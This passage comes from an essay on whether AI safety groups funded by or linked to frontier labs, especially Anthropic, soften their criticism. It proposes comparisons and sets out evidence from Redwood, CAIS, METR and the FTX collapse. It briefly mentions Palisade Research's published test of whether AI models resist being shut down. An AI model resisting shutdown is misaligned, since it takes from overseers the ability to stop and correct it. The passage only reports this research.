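| Testing models, often before release | METR, Apollo Research | None |
| Technical research and training | Redwood Research, FAR AI, MATS | None |
| Policy research | GovAI | AI Now Institute |
| Lobbying for laws | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Public First Action | Encode |
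| Rating and monitoring labs | SaferAI, Future of Life Institute | The Midas Project |
| Calling for a halt or a pause | MIRI (past grants) | PauseAI US |

No activity has enough tied and untied groups to compare. Nearly all evaluators need the labs' permission to test unreleased models, so almost none of those that do such testing are untied. Groups that want a pause seldom have strong ties, and MIRI's entry refers to old grants.

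*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* mentions a possible comparison for METR, Palisade Research, which published a test of whether models resist being shut down. ControlAI now prefers to cite Palisade. An evaluator that worked only on released models would depend less on the labs, but it would learn about dangers only after the public had been exposed to them. A researcher would have to check Palisade's funding and access before treating it as independent of the labs.

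The rows that include both tied and untied groups have very few groups. If a row had two of each, and exactly two of the four criticized a lab, both critics would be untied one time in six even if ties had no effect. With three of each and three critics, all the critics would still be untied one time in twenty by chance. Researchers who checked all six rows would have a good chance of finding a difference that looked meaningful.

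The lobbying groups probably offer the best first comparison. Encode and Public First Action both want laws that bind the labs, but only Public First Action has taken Anthropic's money. Comparing what each said about Anthropic's incidents in the summer of 2026 would at least hold the type of work roughly constant. It would be wise to leave out OpenAI, because it had subpoenaed Encode the year before. The monitoring groups' work is less similar than it seems, since SaferAI scores documents while The Midas Project runs campaigns.

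Sorting whole organizations by strategy may also be a mistake, because one organization can use more than one. Redwood, for example, does technical work with labs and has endorsed two California bills. Classifying each project or statement instead would give more observations, but statements from one group aren't independent, so they would add less evidence than the same number from separate groups.

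### Selection and sincere belief

Selection could also explain some of the gap. The essay *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026) describes how the coming donations from Anthropic's staff could produce it. Groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic carrying on would get more money than groups that want the company to slow down or stop. Donors wouldn't have to coordinate, because they share an employer, a social circle and advisers. A commenter added that selection starts with hiring, since people who join Anthropic already tend to believe in its approach.

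The essay predicts, among other things, that over the next five years groups recommending binding limits on frontier AI will grow more slowly than the field as a whole, and that METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic. The author would admit to being wrong if over half of the field's money came from outside the industry and safety groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

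Public First Action doesn't fit the prediction about binding limits well, because it campaigns for binding rules with Anthropic's money. Donors seem more likely to distinguish between groups that want to regulate frontier development and groups that want to stop it. The essay also predicts that funding from governments and other foundations will dilute the effect if it grows fast enough.

Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made a harsher version of the argument in reply to Shlegeris. He thinks moderates are selected for holding views that sound reasonable in the social circle around the labs and Open Philanthropy. Another reader answered that moderate strategies don't require moderate beliefs. Muehlhauser is an example, since he thinks superintelligence would probably be catastrophic but still puts most of his hope in quiet work.

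Groups seem most likely to mute their criticism about whether Anthropic should be building frontier models, but sincere belief can also make them mild there. Karnofsky told Wiblin that several companies don't want to slow down at all, contrary to many critics' assumption that all the labs would like to and keep racing only because the others do. If everyone who shares his worries left the labs, he expects that progress would slow only slightly and that the remaining companies would be delighted. Someone who believes this has no reason to condemn Anthropic for competing, though the belief would also be convenient for someone afraid to condemn it.

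These explanations should leave different traces:

| Explanation | Before the tie | When the tie starts | When the tie ends | Another trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muting | As critical as similar groups | Criticism of that lab falls | Criticism of that lab rises | Staff say harsher things in private |
| Selection | Already mild | Little change | Little change | Applicants the funder rejected were harsher when they applied |
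| Sincere belief | Holds the view if it already knew the lab | Little change | Little change | Applies the same reasons to rival labs, and changes its mind if the lab's conduct changes |
| Tie changes the strategy | Uses public pressure | Moves to private work | May return to public pressure | New projects and staff suit the lab or funder |

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, outsiders could look for evidence that people's beliefs about the company were sincere. Anyone who had admired the company because of that commitment should have thought less of it afterward. People who had never expected Anthropic to pause, or who admired it for other reasons, had less reason to change their opinion.

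The dates can still mislead, because a group that hopes for a grant may soften its criticism while it is applying. It would then look equally mild before and after the tie, as it would under selection, even though the prospect of money caused the change. The baseline should come from a time when the group had no reason to expect the money. For gifts from Anthropic's staff, that probably means before the pledges became widely known.

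The opposite mistake is also possible. People find it hard to think badly of work by people they like, so an evaluator who spends months with a lab's staff may come to trust the lab without deciding to withhold criticism. Outside groups mostly deal with the labs' safety researchers, who are probably the most likable people there and the least to blame. If this friendliness reduces an organization's criticism, it still counts as muting, because the tie caused the change. A funder's promise never to punish critics wouldn't prevent it.

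Karnofsky's record shows how hard it can be to find out what someone thought before they had any tie to a lab. In a 2024 paper, published before he joined Anthropic, he suggested that labs' safety commitments could include escape clauses for cases where a less careful competitor was close to building a more capable model. Two years later, he led the revision that dropped Anthropic's pause commitment. He therefore had the idea that competition could excuse a lab from its commitments before he took the job. But he was already married to Amodei when he wrote the paper, so it doesn't show what he would have thought with no tie at all.

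### Organizations whose ties changed

No known study has followed an AI safety organization's statements through a change in its ties to labs. Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and METR have had changes large enough to be worth tracing, but the available record supports only rough accounts of them.

Redwood's income had fallen to almost nothing in 2024, and Coefficient Giving made it a large grant in November 2025. Before the grant, Redwood had already endorsed SB 1047 and SB 53, and Shlegeris had published his defense of moderate work, so the grant wasn't why Redwood adopted an inside strategy. Nor did the grant stop Shlegeris from later criticizing the limits OpenAI had put on the investigation of its agents.

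This history is less informative than it seems from the dates. Coefficient had funded Redwood in earlier years, and a group with no income has good reason to hope that a past funder will return. If anything, low revenue in 2024 may have strengthened the tie. In addition, the criticism after the grant was aimed at OpenAI, while Coefficient's closest connections are to Anthropic. It would be more useful to compare what Redwood's leaders said about Anthropic in the year before November 2025 with what they said in the year after.

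The Center for AI Safety had stopped receiving Open Philanthropy's money by late 2024. If that money had been holding back its criticism of Anthropic, the criticism should have increased afterward. The record on bills doesn't show whether it did, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the bill that came after the money stopped. The center also kept its funding from Tallinn and its director's link to xAI, so losing one of several ties may not have changed much.

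In 2026, METR published its most damaging findings about OpenAI and also severely criticized Anthropic. Worsening incidents and more capable models explain this harsher criticism of both companies better than the end of its founder's ties to OpenAI. The founder, Barnes, sold her OpenAI shares in 2023, and OpenAI released her from her exit agreement in 2024. That timing is consistent with her ties having held METR back, but she had no similar tie to Anthropic that ended.

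In all of these cases, the organization or its funder had some say in when the tie changed, unlike when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had promised money to many nonprofits linked to effective altruism, and Transformer recounts that the collapse hurt groups that were counting on that money. FTX was also a large investor in Anthropic, so its grantees suddenly lost an indirect tie to Anthropic for reasons unrelated to anything they had said about AI.

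A researcher could compare those grantees with similar groups that had other funders, before and after the collapse. The comparison group is essential because OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, and public discussion of the labs soon increased. Few safety groups had publicly criticized any lab before then, so counts of earlier criticism would be very low. Some grantees turned to Open Philanthropy, replacing one indirect tie to Anthropic with another, so the study would have to exclude them or analyze them separately.
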